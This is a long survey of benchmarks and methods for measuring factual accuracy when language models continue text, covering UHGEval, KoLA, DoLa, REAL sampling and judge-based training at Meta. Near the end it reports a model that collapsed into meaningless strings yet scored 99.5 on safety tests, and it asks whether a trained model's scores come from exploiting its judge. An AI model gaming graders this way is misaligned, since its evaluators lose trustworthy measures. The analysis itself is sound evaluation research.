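| Xinyu2-70B | 52.94 | 55.04 | 57.93 | 33.93 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.04 | 57.42 | 55.20 | 28.47 | 44.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 52.86 | 50.58 | 54.74 | 32.95 | 45.9 |
| Baichuan2-53B | 52.13 | 50.81 | 54.67 | 26.45 | 49.4 |
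| Aquila-34B | 53.62 | 49.86 | 54.29 | 34.36 | 43.8 |
| Xinyu-7B | 49.58 | 48.66 | 50.58 | 28.64 | 49.8 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 51.63 | 46.88 | 50.23 | 25.51 | 46.0 |
| InternLM-20B | 50.92 | 51.01 | 49.43 | 31.10 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.72 | 50.02 | 49.03 | 27.74 | 39.0 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 50.80 | 43.87 | 43.59 | 24.53 | 46.3 |

All eleven models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the way it changes between tests still matters. GPT-4-1106 ranked first in the choosing test and fifth in the writing test. Aquila-34B had the highest keyword precision in writing but ranked sixth in choosing and did no better than chance at judging sentences.

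The table gives little support for Liang and colleagues' suggestion that Aquila did well because its continuations were fairly short. Aquila's texts were only one character shorter than GPT-4-1106's, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the shortest texts but scored much lower. Across the eleven models, the correlation between length and keyword precision is only about 0.1.

A likelier reason is that writing requires a different skill. To get high keyword precision, a model has to produce the names and phrases that the journalist used later in the story. It can do this by sticking to the subject's obvious vocabulary, even if it can't tell true statements from false ones. Liang's group also points out that the GPT models had little Chinese text in their training data, which would make it harder for them to match a Chinese journalist's wording.

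Xinyu2-70B did well at both choosing continuations and writing them. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that domain-specific training helps, since the model had extra training on Chinese news. But their own institute developed Xinyu with Xinhua, and the training data may have included some of the test articles, so the result could reflect memory of these stories rather than general skill with news.

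Most models scored close to 50 per cent when choosing between the two continuations because the test is hard without the article. The prefix might report a local award or a basketball game, and the continuations give different details. A careful reader who hadn't followed the story would often have to guess too. ChatGLM2-6B scored well below 50 per cent, so its choices must have been biased towards the faulty text, perhaps because it favoured machine-written sentences over a journalist's. The two continuations differ in style as well as content, a problem that News-FACTOR reduces by changing only a few words.

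Scores also depend on which model wrote the faulty text. To check whether Baichuan's large share mattered, Liang and colleagues recalculated the judging and choosing results on 1,635 items, 327 from each of the five models that generated the text. The order of the models being tested changed little, and they concluded the imbalance was unimportant. But GPT-4-1106's choosing score rose from 60.35 to 65.34 per cent, a gain about as large as its lead over the earlier GPT-4. Baichuan's errors were evidently harder for it to detect than those of the other models.

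The models also did not all answer the same questions. Baichuan2-53B gave usable answers to only 1,478 of the 5,130 sentence-judging items, while several others answered all of them. If the items it failed to answer were mainly about difficult stories, its score is too high.

### Results by type of news

The researchers sorted the stories into four types and reported choosing accuracy for each. The last column is the simple average over all eleven models:

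| Type of news | Items | GPT-4-1106 (%) | Xinyu2-70B (%) | All models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: science, technology, health | 320 | 68.73 | 63.13 | 56.5 |
| Documents: politics, law, military, education | 1,242 | 60.19 | 61.47 | 54.4 |
| Numbers: sport, economy, markets | 2,431 | 62.04 | 57.07 | 52.1 |
| General: society, culture, weather, accidents | 1,148 | 54.77 | 54.46 | 51.4 |

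Models did best on knowledge stories and worst on general news. Liang and colleagues think this is because training data contains a lot of science and official records but little about minor local events. A science story may also state facts that appear in many other texts, whereas a traffic accident may have only one report.

The lead for knowledge stories is less certain than it looks in the table. With 320 items, GPT-4-1106's score has a margin of error of about ±5 points, though the average over eleven models also shows this lead.

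### Word overlap is a poor measure of truth

Liang and colleagues also scored the writing test with BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences, and with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps:

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared series / (words in text 1 + words in text 2)

Suppose an article about the Golden Gate Bridge continues, "The bridge opened in May 1937 after four years of work." A model that writes the same sentence with the wrong year, "1947", matches 10 of the 11 words and scores 2 × 10 / 22, or 0.91. Another model writes a true sentence, "Cars first crossed the Golden Gate on 28 May 1937." The longest series of words it shares with the article in the same order is "the … May 1937", so it scores only 2 × 3 / 21, or 0.29.

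BLEU and ROUGE-L scores therefore depend mostly on phrasing. In UHGEval, GPT-4-1106 was the best at choosing the accurate continuation but had the lowest BLEU score of the eleven models, 8.62 per cent. Aquila had the highest keyword precision and the lowest ROUGE-L. Keyword precision ignores most ordinary words, but a true sentence with new details still scores poorly on all three measures.

### KoLA asks each model to write twice

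*KoLA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of world knowledge with 19 tasks, two of which ask models to continue a text. The prefixes come from Wikipedia articles about events and from news and fiction published within the previous 90 days. Each of the two tests has 95 items. Yu, Wang and colleagues tried to make ROUGE-L more useful by reducing the influence of style.

In KoLA, annotators mark each event in the original continuation, along with details such as who did what to whom, before any model writes. The model then writes two continuations, one from the opening alone and one from the opening and the list of events.

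One opening describes the death of Freddie Gray in Baltimore in 2015 and ends with the suspension of six police officers. The event list includes the criminal charges against the officers. If the model's first continuation also describes charges, it should resemble the second. The score is the average of three ROUGE-L comparisons:

Score = [R(free, original) + R(free, guided) + R(guided, original)] / 3

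Here "free" text is written from the opening alone, and "guided" text is written with the events. The middle comparison is new. Because the same model wrote both texts, their style should be similar, and any difference should come mainly from the events.

This has a weakness, because a model that ignores the event list may write the same text twice. Yu and colleagues added the other two comparisons to guard against this, but they may not be enough. Suppose a model ignores the events and writes the same text twice, and that text scores 0.2 against the original. The model's score is (0.2 + 1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.47. Another model that follows the events closely and gets 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 averages only 0.33.

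KoLA scores each model relative to the others on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score is not the percentage of correct statements. In the second round (September 2023), an InstructGPT model came first overall, with 54.4 on Wikipedia and 56.8 on new texts. GPT-4 came second, with 48.6 and 58.9.

As a check, 14 annotators rated the free continuations from the first round on a 1-to-5 scale. The comparison between a model's two texts correlated at 0.61 with their ratings for faithfulness, or how well the text avoided conflicts with the real world. Leaving this comparison out of the score lowered the score's correlation with overall quality by 32 per cent, so the comparison seems useful.

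The rankings still differed greatly for some models. The annotators rated BLOOM and GPT-NeoX highest for overall quality, although they had ranked 27th and 21st out of 28 on the automatic score. GPT-4 had the highest rating for faithfulness, 3.75, while BLOOM had one of the lowest, 2.00. Readers may like a continuation for its fluency or originality even if its facts are wrong, so a single quality rating is a poor substitute for a factual label.

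The fiction half of the new texts, which comes from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, also doesn't fit a factuality test. A story can continue in many ways, so a model that invents a different next scene loses points for not matching the author's, even though it has made no factual mistake.

### Wikipedia continuations from the MIND study

To test MIND, a detector that tries to recognise a language model's errors from its internal activity as it writes, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people label sentences that models had written. Their dataset, introduced in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, is called HELM but is unrelated to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*.

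Su and colleagues gave six open models the title and first sentence of a Wikipedia article to continue, as in Massarelli's study. Annotators split the text into sentences and checked each one against Wikipedia, then against Google if Wikipedia had nothing relevant. They used a separate label, "unverifiable", for sentences that neither Wikipedia nor the top 20 search results confirmed. Two people labelled each sentence, and the study kept only those on which both agreed.

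The table shows the published labels for each model. The last two columns give the correlation between those labels and two detectors, MIND and a version of GPT-4 that answered yes or no from its own knowledge:

| Model | Sentences | Labelled as hallucination (%) | MIND | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 521 | 50.1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| GPT-J-6B | 572 | 30.1 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 565 | 43.0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
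| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 617 | 49.9 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 596 | 55.2 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 566 | 32.0 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The rows add up to 3,437 sentences, and 1,494 of them (43 per cent) are labelled as hallucinations. The paper gives the total as 3,582 in one place and 3,342 in another.

Surprisingly, GPT-J, an older and smaller model, has the lowest error rate, and Llama 2 Chat 13B has the highest. The two label columns in the published table may be swapped, and the detector scores offer some evidence for this. One simple detector had almost no correlation with GPT-J's labels (−0.03) but still had an area under the curve of 0.70. This makes sense if the curve plots precision against recall, because a useless detector then scores about the share of positive cases.

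The same detector scored 0.76 on whole passages, up from 0.70 on sentences. A passage counts as a hallucination if any of its sentences does, so hallucinations should be more common among passages. The rise therefore suggests that the positive cases are hallucinations. If so, hallucinations made up about 70 per cent of GPT-J's sentences rather than 30, and 57 per cent of all six models' sentences rather than 43.

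GPT-4's low correlations are a reason to be cautious about LLM judges that work without evidence. Its prompt contained the text to judge but no Wikipedia page or search results. In UHGEval, by contrast, GPT-4 had the original article when it labelled keywords.

Su and colleagues trained MIND on automatic labels, which they also made with a continuation test. They cut a Wikipedia article just before a name and had the model continue. They labelled the continuation accurate if it began with the correct name, and a hallucination if the name was missing from the sentence. This method takes little effort but is crude. If an article said that the FBI caught Whitey Bulger in "Santa Monica" and the model wrote "California", the method would label a correct answer a hallucination.

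The method still worked fairly well when judged against the human labels, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.52. But the automatic labels suit only some kinds of text. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares hallucination detectors on many tasks, includes MIND but trains it on the benchmark's own labelled examples instead.

### What human labels add and what they cost

People can recognise a true sentence that shares few words with the reference, which an overlap score cannot do. They can also correct an automatic judge that flags too many continuations. UHGEval's annotators rejected 38 per cent of the continuations that GPT-4 had flagged, although some of these were unsuitable for other reasons.

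The annotators saw only the texts that GPT-4 had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but could not find errors it had missed. They also read GPT-4's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Labelling a random sample without seeing GPT-4's verdicts would have measured both problems.

The annotation was fairly cheap. Nine annotators with master's degrees in journalism spent about 40 seconds on each item and earned 3 yuan per item on top of their salaries. If they checked each of the 8,314 flagged continuations once, the checking took about 92 hours and cost about 25,000 yuan (roughly US$3,500), not counting salaries or the three people who reviewed their work. The whole process took 22 days. Checking was quick because the annotators already had the article and GPT-4 had marked the suspicious words. Su's annotators had to search for evidence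 themselves, which probably took much longer.

KoLA's costs recur because it needs new texts for every round. Yu and colleagues spent US$400 to 420 per round on labelling events, even though software had already marked likely events. Only 67 per cent of this work passed a first quality check.

### How far annotators agree

None of these three projects reports how often people agreed on whether a continuation was accurate. Liang and colleagues give no agreement figure. Yu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 for marking events in human-written text, but none for the ratings of the models' texts. For comparison, Massarelli's annotators had a kappa of 0.66 on generated sentences.

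Su and colleagues removed every sentence on which their two annotators disagreed. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the sentences are also easier. Annotators disagree over ambiguous wording and weak evidence, which are common in real continuations. A detector will therefore probably score higher on this dataset than it would on everything the models wrote.

*The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports annotator agreement for a related dataset, HILT. Fifteen models wrote passages based on New York Times tweets and on headlines from the fact-checking site Politifact, so HILT isn't a continuation test. The labelling is similar, though, because annotators decide whether each sentence contains a hallucination and of what kind. On the basic label, which also separates two broad types of hallucination, three graduate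 students had a kappa of 0.79 for the tweets and 0.76 for the headlines. Agreement on the severity of errors was lower, at 0.62 for the headlines.

These figures may not apply to the published labels, which came from paid workers on Mechanical Turk. Rawte and colleagues also used a very broad definition of hallucination. For the prompt "Capital of France", they counted a passage as a mild hallucination if it correctly named Paris but added that it is the world's fashion capital, because the prompt had not asked for that detail. Annotators can agree closely when applying such a rule, even though it does not measure whether a sentence is true.

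## Later experiments on decoding and training

Human labelling is too slow for comparing dozens of versions of one model, so researchers testing a new decoding rule or training method mostly rely on automatic scores. They keep the prefixes and the starting model fixed and measure how the change affects the score. A higher score may mean the model states facts more accurately, but the score can also rise because the model writes less, avoids specifics or repeats safe sentences.

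### REAL sampling adjusts the threshold

Nucleus sampling uses the same threshold p for every token. After "The screenwriter of the film was", a model that hasn't learned the answer may spread its probability over many names, nearly all of them wrong. At the start of a new sentence, it also spreads its probability widely, but most of the options are fine. The spread can be similar in both cases, so the spread alone doesn't show where a low threshold is needed.

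Chang and colleagues use model size to tell them apart. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, and it is usually lower in larger models. If a model is uncertain because it lacks a fact, entropy should keep falling as models grow. If the text could really go many ways, entropy should level off. The researchers measured it in seven sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and extended the curve to an imaginary model of infinite size. REAL sampling sets the threshold from the gap:

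residual entropy = entropy of the model − estimated entropy at infinite size

p = exp(−residual entropy / T)

T controls how varied the text is. With T = 2, p is 0.90 when the residual entropy is 0.2 and 0.37 when it is 2.

Running seven models for every token would be slow, so a 70-million-parameter model predicts the curve from the last 40 tokens. A model this small can't store facts such as who wrote a film, but it can learn where names usually begin. In one example it predicted a high risk of error at "New", the first word of a name. A threshold based on the large model's own entropy did worse than one based on the small model's estimate of it. Chang and colleagues suggest that caution is more useful where text is generally hard to predict than where one particular model is uncertain.

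They tested Pythia 6.9B on FactualityPrompts. The table gives automatic scores, in per cent, for 28,000 continuations, and readers' average factuality rating for 100 continuations. Diversity here is the share of distinct word pairs.

| Decoding rule | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Repetition | Diversity | Readers' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.6 | 40.2 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 2.15 |
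| REAL sampling | 38.9 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 26.6 | 2.32 |
| Contrastive decoding | 40.0 | 9.4 | 4.1 | 28.5 | 2.47 |
| REAL with contrastive decoding | 38.5 | 11.4 | 3.2 | 25.5 | 2.48 |

More repetition can't explain REAL's gain over nucleus sampling, because repetition fell slightly. Less informative text is also an unlikely cause, since readers rated REAL's continuations as slightly more informative (3.53 against 3.46). REAL's text was a little less varied, which by itself tends to help accuracy, but REAL also did better when the researchers compared the two methods at equal diversity across a range of settings.

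The gain is small, however. In pairwise comparisons of the ratings, REAL scored higher than nucleus sampling for factuality in 26 per cent of cases and lower in 20.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. Adding REAL to contrastive decoding raised the entailment ratio by 2 points, but readers saw practically no difference in factuality, rating the combination higher in 23.5 per cent of comparisons and lower in 23 per cent. The human test may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

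Chang and colleagues were surprised to find that REAL sampling could have slightly lower named-entity error than greedy decoding. REAL becomes greedy decoding as T approaches zero, so one might expect its accuracy to peak there. One possible reason for the result is that greedy decoding always opens a sentence with the most probable word, even if that leads to a fact the model hasn't learned. REAL can vary the opening and still choose the name that follows with little randomness. Named-entity error is the weaker of the two factuality scores, but Massarelli's human labels had also shown greedy decoding to be no more precise than sampling with low randomness.

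The small predictor also worked on models it had not been trained with. It improved OPT-6.7B and OpenLLaMA2-7B, and it raised the scores of factual-nucleus sampling, Lee's rule that lowers the threshold as a sentence goes on. The predictor added about 11 per cent to the running time.

### How contrastive decoding works

REAL sampling has no natural score on FACTOR because it changes only which tokens the model may draw. FACTOR can measure the effect of contrastive decoding, which changes the token probabilities.

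The original method subtracts the predictions of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert". DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), from Chuang and colleagues, does something similar within one model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-7B, and normally only the last produces probabilities. DoLa also takes a provisional prediction from an earlier layer and scores each token by how much its probability has grown since:

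score = log P(token at the final layer) − log P(token at the early layer)

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, perhaps because it is a plausible word there, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the upper layers. These invented numbers show the effect:

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early | Probability under DoLa |
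|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Tacoma | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 | excluded |

DoLa would choose "Olympia" instead of "Seattle", the choice under ordinary greedy decoding. The probability of "Tacoma" grew the most proportionally, but from almost nothing. DoLa excludes such tokens by removing any whose final probability is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

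DoLa chooses the early layer separately for each token. It searches a range of layers and picks the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. In LLaMA-7B, predictions for names and dates such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had stopped changing by the middle layers.

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), by the group behind REAL sampling, offers a reason why subtracting an amateur model's scores can help. The paper proves that the result matches the predictions of a larger, hypothetical model if each token's raw score changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. For Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 70M, with the amateur's scores at half weight, the hypothetical model would have about 680 billion parameters.

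Extrapolating along a straight line can overshoot. If the answer to a question is "bees" and even the amateur model gets it right, the probability of "bees" can barely rise, so the method may choose "invertebrates", a rarer word to which only the expert model gives appreciable probability. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". To correct it, they use models of intermediate size to estimate the curve more carefully. Combined with an adjustable threshold, this method gave Pythia 6.9B the factuality of nucleus sampling at p = 0.4 and the diversity of p = 0.7 on FactualityPrompts.

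### DoLa on ten open models

In July 2026, Sakai and colleagues published FACTOR results for DoLa and three variants. The variants choose the early layer by its *attention*, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The table gives the change in accuracy from the ordinary model, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest results of the three variants:

| Model | Wikipedia, DoLa | Wikipedia, variants | News, DoLa | News, variants |
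|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +3.8 | +3.7 to +4.3 | +3.5 | +3.3 to +3.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | +3.7 | +3.7 to +4.0 | +1.8 | +2.0 to +2.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | +0.7 | +0.3 to +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.7 to +3.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | −1.7 | −1.3 to −1.0 | +0.7 | +2.4 to +2.5 |
| Gemma-7B | +2.8 | +2.7 to +3.6 | +0.8 | −1.3 to −0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.0 | +3.8 to +3.9 | 0.0 | −0.6 to +0.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +3.5 | +3.2 to +3.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 to −0.8 |
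| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +5.1 | +4.4 to +5.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 to +0.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −12.0 | −12.4 to −7.1 | −21.2 | −23.7 to −15.0 |
| Phi-2 | +3.9 | +0.5 to +4.2 | +3.9 | +0.8 to +3.6 |

On Wikipedia, DoLa helped eight of the ten models, seven of them by about 3 to 5 points. On news, only LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Phi-2 gained more than 1 point. Half a point on news is about five of the 1,036 items, so most of the news results show no clear effect. All three variants lowered the news accuracy of Gemma-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

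In the first LLaMA family, the Wikipedia gain shrinks as the model grows. Chuang's group had found the same trend in 2023, with the gain falling from 3.6 points at 7 billion parameters to 0.2 at 65 billion. Sakai's group found a loss at 65 billion, but it ran the two largest models with weights rounded to eight bits to save memory, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, there is little sign that the method helps a model that already does well.

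The paper does not explain why Gemma-2-2B lost so much accuracy on both datasets. DoLa also reduced the same model's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 42.6 to 3.0 but raised its scores on two others. These erratic results suggest a technical mismatch between the method and this model. The researchers did exclude the lowest layer for models that use the same weights for input and output, because that layer's prediction is then close to a copy of the input word. They did the same for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which improved.

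The published scores may overstate the methods' performance, because the researchers used FACTOR itself to choose the range of early layers. They had only two to four ranges to choose from, so the effect should be small.

### What the FACTOR gains measure

These gains can't come from shorter or more repetitive writing, because the model generates no text. But it is unclear whether they come from knowledge that emerges in the upper layers.

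For all the first LLaMA models, the lowest range of layers worked best on FACTOR, and DoLa tends to pick the lowest layer available. That layer's prediction probably reflects little more than how common a word is and which words often go together. Subtracting it would remove some of common words' advantage, much as Srey's comparison of two introductions does. This improves scoring but need not involve any factual knowledge.

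The rule that excludes improbable tokens could matter even more. When Chuang and colleagues score a sentence, they assign each excluded token −1,000, and Sakai's group followed their protocol. Ordinary log-probabilities are mostly single digits, so the excluded tokens dominate the average. If a true sentence of 20 tokens has two excluded tokens and a false version has three, the averages are roughly −100 and −150, whatever the layers contribute. Testing an ordinary model with the same exclusion rule but no subtraction would show how much of the gain comes from each part.

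A better FACTOR score is also weak evidence of what the model would write. Chuang's group found that DoLa was sometimes more likely to repeat earlier sentences, so they penalized repeated tokens when the model wrote text, but did not need to do so for FACTOR. The FACTOR score therefore comes from a different setup than the one used for writing. Sakai and colleagues suggest testing free writing next. Some newer papers already do this, including *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which compares its own decoding method with DoLa on answers to questions and longer texts.

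### Training on continuations

Tan and colleagues, at Meta, turned the prefix-continuation test into a way of training a model, which they call *self-improving pretraining*. They released the study in January 2026 and later gave it a new title. Instead of learning to predict the next token, the model writes a whole passage, and a stronger model grades the result:

1. A program cuts a document into chunks of 128 tokens. One chunk serves as the original continuation, and the text before it is the prefix.
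2. The model writes 16 continuations of the prefix, each 128 tokens long. This was a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary pretraining.
3. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, acts as judge. It reads the prefix, the original continuation and one new continuation, and gives a reward of 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one.
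4. The same judge compares the 16 continuations in pairs for coherence and general quality. The share of comparisons that a continuation wins is added to its reward.
5. Training raises the probability of the best-scoring continuation relative to the worst.

In an invented example, one continuation describes a town vividly but gives a founding date that contradicts the original. It wins 12 of its 15 comparisons and scores 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. Another describes the town only as old and having a market. It wins 3 of 15 and scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Training would favour the vaguer text, because the factuality reward counts errors and gives no credit for correct details.

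Tan and colleagues compared the result with the original model and with one that had received more ordinary training on the same collection of text:

| Test | Original | More ordinary training | Trained with the judge | Graded by GPT-OSS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prefixes | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 | yes |
| FActScore biographies | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 | yes |
| HaluEval dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 | yes |
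| HaluEval questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 | yes |
| HaluEval summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 | yes |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 | no |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 | no |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 | mostly |

The FActScore and HaluEval figures are win rates against the original model, which is why that model scores about 50. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test, so the average is not a percentage of true statements.

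Giving the judge more continuations to choose from raised the score on held-out prefixes from 37.8 with 2 continuations per prefix to 43.6 with 4, 60.0 with 8 and 63.5 with 16.

### Results that do not depend on the judge

The largest gain is on the held-out prefixes, the test most like the training. GPT-OSS-120B scored them using the same instructions as in training and was again given the original continuation. If the model had learned to exploit a weakness in this judge, its score would rise even without a real improvement. FActScore and HaluEval use different texts and instructions but the same judge.

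The model gained 5 to 7 points on TruthfulQA, which does not involve the judge. This is the study's best independent evidence of better factuality, although the test covers common misconceptions and the model chooses from fixed answers.

The average over eight standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, which also did not use the judge, rose from 47.6 to 50.5. But a model trained with the quality reward alone reached 50.8, so the gain can't be attributed to the factuality reward. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the factuality-trained model scored 27.9 per cent, up from 26.4, compared with 25 for guessing. The training evidently added little knowledge of that kind.

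### Repetitive or cautious text

Shorter text does not explain the factuality gain, because the continuations have a fixed length. Less repetition might, since the evaluation used greedy decoding, under which small models often loop. In direct comparisons, the judge found the factuality-trained model less repetitive than the original in 81.4 per cent of cases. The figure for the quality-trained model was higher, at 87.9 per cent, but its factuality average was only 43.6, so removing loops does not produce the gain by itself.

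Caution is harder to rule out as an explanation for the trained model's gain. Tan and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 8B, a larger model with far more knowledge, which scored 66.4 per cent on MMLU. On the held-out prefixes it scored 32.4, below the original small model's 36.6 and about half the trained model's 63.5. However, it slightly outscored the trained model on the FActScore biographies and on TruthfulQA. One likely reason for its low prefix score is that it writes more specific text. A single clear error anywhere in 128 tokens is enough for the label "definite hallucination", so each extra name or date adds another chance to fail.

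Counting facts would help to settle whether caution explains the trained model's score in Meta's study. *Factuality on Demand* (2026), a study of the trade-off between accuracy and detail, reports both the share of correct facts in a text and the total number of facts. If Meta's model stated as many facts as it did before training and got more of them right, caution could not explain its score.

The same paper from Meta reports an extreme example of a single score rewarding useless text. In a separate experiment on offensive and harmful text, one model trained on its own unjudged continuations collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols, but scored 99.5 on the safety tests. The quality reward is meant to prevent such collapse, but it comes from the same judge.

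### Choosing the judge

Before training, Tan and colleagues compared three possible judges on 200 prefixes. They tried five sets of instructions that included the original continuation and four that did not. The table gives the percentage of texts that each judge labelled a definite hallucination:

| Text judged | Instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's continuation | strictest, with original | 94.4 | 93.4 | 81.6 |
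| Model's continuation | version used in training, with original | 62.5 | 54.8 | 24.7 |
| Model's continuation | most lenient, with original | 44.2 | 43.4 | 15.5 |
| Model's continuation | similar to training version, no original | 43.4 | 53.0 | 9.5 |
| Original continuation | similar to training version, no original | 2.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

Changing only the wording of the judge's instructions could halve the apparent error rate. The strictest version also penalised text that did not follow logically from the prefix, while the most lenient told the judge to lean towards "no hallucination" when unsure. Showing GPT-4o the original continuation made it label many more texts as definite hallucinations. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of definite hallucinations hardly changed, but the share of texts judged free of hallucination fell from 26 to 12 per cent and the share labelled as possible hallucinations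 rose.

The researchers read some of the verdicts themselves, decided that GPT-4o was the most reliable judge, and used its labels as the standard for the other two. When given the original continuation, GPT-OSS-120B matched GPT-4o's labels on 73 per cent of texts on average, compared with 55 per cent for the Llama model. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 57 to 95 per cent across the five sets of instructions, but high agreement can be misleading. Under the strictest instructions, both models rejected more than 93 per cent of the texts, so random labels in the same proportions would match on about 88 per cent.

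The last row of the table is the most worrying for a training judge. Without a reference, GPT-OSS-120B called 21 per cent of the original, mostly human-written passages definitely false. Some web text is false, but GPT-4o flagged only 2 per cent of the same passages, so many of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts were probably false alarms. In training, the judge is also given the original continuation, which can protect details that appear there but not true details that the model adds itself. A judge that rejects true details it doesn't recognize would train the model to leave them out.

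## What the continuation is checked against

The same judge can rate the same text differently when the reference changes. In Meta's study, GPT-4o found many more definite hallucinations when it was given the original continuation.

The tests described so far use four kinds of reference. FactualityPrompts uses the one Wikipedia page associated with the prefix, while Massarelli's checker searches all of Wikipedia. FACTOR takes the original continuation as the true answer, and UHGEval compares the model's text with the rest of the news article. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used a fifth, the open web. They collected about 7,900 names from real conversations with chatbots, asked 15 models for a paragraph on each, and checked the answers against pages from a Google search.

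### One continuation, five references

Suppose that in March a newspaper reports the closure of the Aldon Bridge, an invented bridge in which engineers have found cracks. A model continues the opening: "Ruth Hale designed the bridge, which opened in 1931. About 9,000 vehicles cross it each day, and it should reopen in June." Someone checks this in October and finds the following:

- The bridge's Wikipedia page gives the opening year as 1932, by mistake, and has nothing on the other points.
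- The Wikipedia page on Ruth Hale lists the bridge among her designs, with the correct year, 1931.
- The next sentence of the news story is about a diversion.
- The rest of the story includes the traffic figure and the council's plan to reopen in June.
- The web has all of these facts, a programme from the 1931 opening ceremony, and a report that the bridge reopened only in September.

| Claim | The bridge's page | All of Wikipedia | Next sentence | Rest of the story | Open web |
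|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale designed it | unverifiable | supported | unverifiable | unverifiable | supported |
| It opened in 1931 | refuted | depends on the page | unverifiable | unverifiable | supported |
| 9,000 vehicles a day | unverifiable | unverifiable | unverifiable | supported | supported |
| It should reopen in June | unverifiable | unverifiable | unverifiable | supported | refuted |
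| Share supported | 0% | 25% or 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

The score ranges from 0 to 75 per cent, even though no checker has misread anything. The web contains both opening years because it includes Wikipedia, so the checker has to accept the programme's year over Wikipedia's. The "next sentence" column shows why the original continuation works for FACTOR's fixed choices but not for free writing.

### What the reference leaves out

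Many scoring methods count a statement as an error if the reference page doesn't mention it, even though it may be true. Checking against a wider set of sources helps, since some subjects have no page at all. In WildHallucinations, 52 per cent of the names had no Wikipedia page. People ask chatbots about these subjects, but a test that takes its prefixes from Wikipedia can't include them.

Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on names with and without a Wikipedia page, and all eight did worse on those without. This suggests that tests based on Wikipedia overstate how accurate models are on the subjects people ask about. But part of the gap may arise because less has probably been written elsewhere about subjects without a page, so the checker will fail to confirm more true claims about them.

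Such failures are common even on the open web. When the researchers reviewed the claims their checker had marked as unsupported for 50 names, they found that 19 to 27 per cent, depending on the model, were not real mistakes. The comparison of names with and without a page scored each text 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o's texts averaged 27 claims, of which about two were marked as unsupported. If a fifth of those marked claims were false alarms, each text would contain about 0.4 false alarms on average, enough to give some error-free texts a score of 0.

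Popular subjects also score better than obscure ones, as Massarelli's group found when they tried randomly selected pages. The model may have learned less about an obscure subject, or the page may be too short to confirm correct statements. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels by how central each is in the encyclopedia's network of links, and had a language model write 5,000 short questions from them. Every answer was on the page, so short pages could not explain wrong answers, yet models still generally answered fewer questions correctly on the less central pages. Lack of knowledge is therefore part of the explanation, and both problems probably lower the score of a free continuation about an obscure subject.

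### Errors and contradictions in Wikipedia

Wikipedia contains some errors and contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the contradictions are. Its system, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search Wikipedia for evidence against a given fact, and people then check what it finds. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 facts drawn at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. People confirmed that 23 of those, or 3.3 per cent of the sample, contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99 per cent confidence.

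The researchers call this a lower bound because CLAIRE may miss contradictions. It is not an error rate, because when two pages disagree, one of them may be right, and an error that appears on only one page may not contradict anything.

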